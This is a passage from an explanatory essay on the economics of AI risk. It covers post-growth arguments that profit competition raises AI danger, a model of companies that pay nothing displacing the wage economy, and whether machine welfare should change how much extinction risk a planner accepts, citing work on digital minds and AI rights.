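The planner takes the size of the risk as given. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that pursuing growth increases the risk. They belong to the *post-growth* school of economics, whose members want rich countries to aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of a higher GDP. In their view, competition for profit rewards speed over safety, and developing powerful AI in an economy built around endless growth would train the AI to pursue it too.

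Pueyo reaches a similar conclusion even if every AI system does exactly what its company wants. Companies grow by reinvesting what is left after paying wages, dividends, interest and taxes, so those that pay people less grow faster. The gap widens every year, as it did between the two families in the previous section. If nothing stops this process, companies that pay people nothing take over the economy, and even rich shareholders lose their income. Pueyo hopes this prospect will persuade the rich to support change.

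O'Neill and colleagues want AI systems that aim for enough rather than as much as possible, and they prefer tools to independent agents. They would also cap resource use. A cap on energy use would directly limit waste heat, and a cap on land use could leave room to grow food.

Jones's results give some support to people who think the economy has grown enough. If γ is 2 or more, people who are already rich gain little from becoming much richer, so they lose little by giving up growth. Medicine is an exception, since someone with an incurable disease may not agree that the economy has grown enough. People in poor countries may not agree either.

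Competition is a bigger problem for the proposal. A country that slowed down alone would leave the most powerful AI to others, and armies would want it even if nobody cared about GDP. But Pueyo's outcome isn't inevitable, because it depends on governments barely interfering with markets. Real governments can tax companies, and shareholders can insist on dividends.

### Whose welfare counts?

All these calculations include only human welfare. If machines could have good or bad lives, total welfare wouldn't necessarily fall to zero when people died out. In the earlier example, AI raises human welfare from 100 to 125, and the planner accepts up to a 20% risk of extinction. If the machines that outlived people would have a total welfare of 50, the acceptable risk would rise to 33%. If their welfare would be 100 or more, the planner would accept any risk. But if they would suffer, with a welfare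 of −125, the acceptable risk would fall to 10%.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, discusses how people might live alongside such machines. Salib and Goldstein cite it for the point that reproducing software is as easy as copying and pasting, so machines could soon vastly outnumber people. If a trillion machines each had a hundredth of a person's welfare, their total welfare would exceed that of the 8 billion people alive today.

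People could take machine welfare seriously without letting machines replace them. In a very large economy, reserving 1% of resources for people might support everyone and would leave 99% for the machines. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes using people's rights not to suffer certain harms as the basis for limits on AI behaviour, and leaves open the possibility of extending those rights to animals and digital minds.

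Nobody knows whether a machine can have welfare, though. As Salib and Goldstein explain, some theories of consciousness concern how information flows through a mind, which a computer might reproduce, while others require a body or a biological brain. Philosophers also disagree about whether an entity must feel pleasure or pain to matter morally or whether having goals is enough. A planner who guessed wrong could let humanity die out for the sake of machines that felt nothing, or ignore machine suffering on an enormous scale.

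Salib and Goldstein would base AI rights on how AI systems behave, which avoids the question of whether they are conscious. They doubt that people would make large sacrifices for machines anyway, given how people treat farm animals. If some machines turned out to be conscious, the right to own things and make contracts would let them pursue whatever was good for them, even if people didn't know what that was.

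Someone could also accept that machine welfare matters and still deny that it could make up for human extinction, since the machines' happiness would do nothing for the people who had died. The planner's rule leaves out this objection because it ranks outcomes only by the sum of everyone's welfare.
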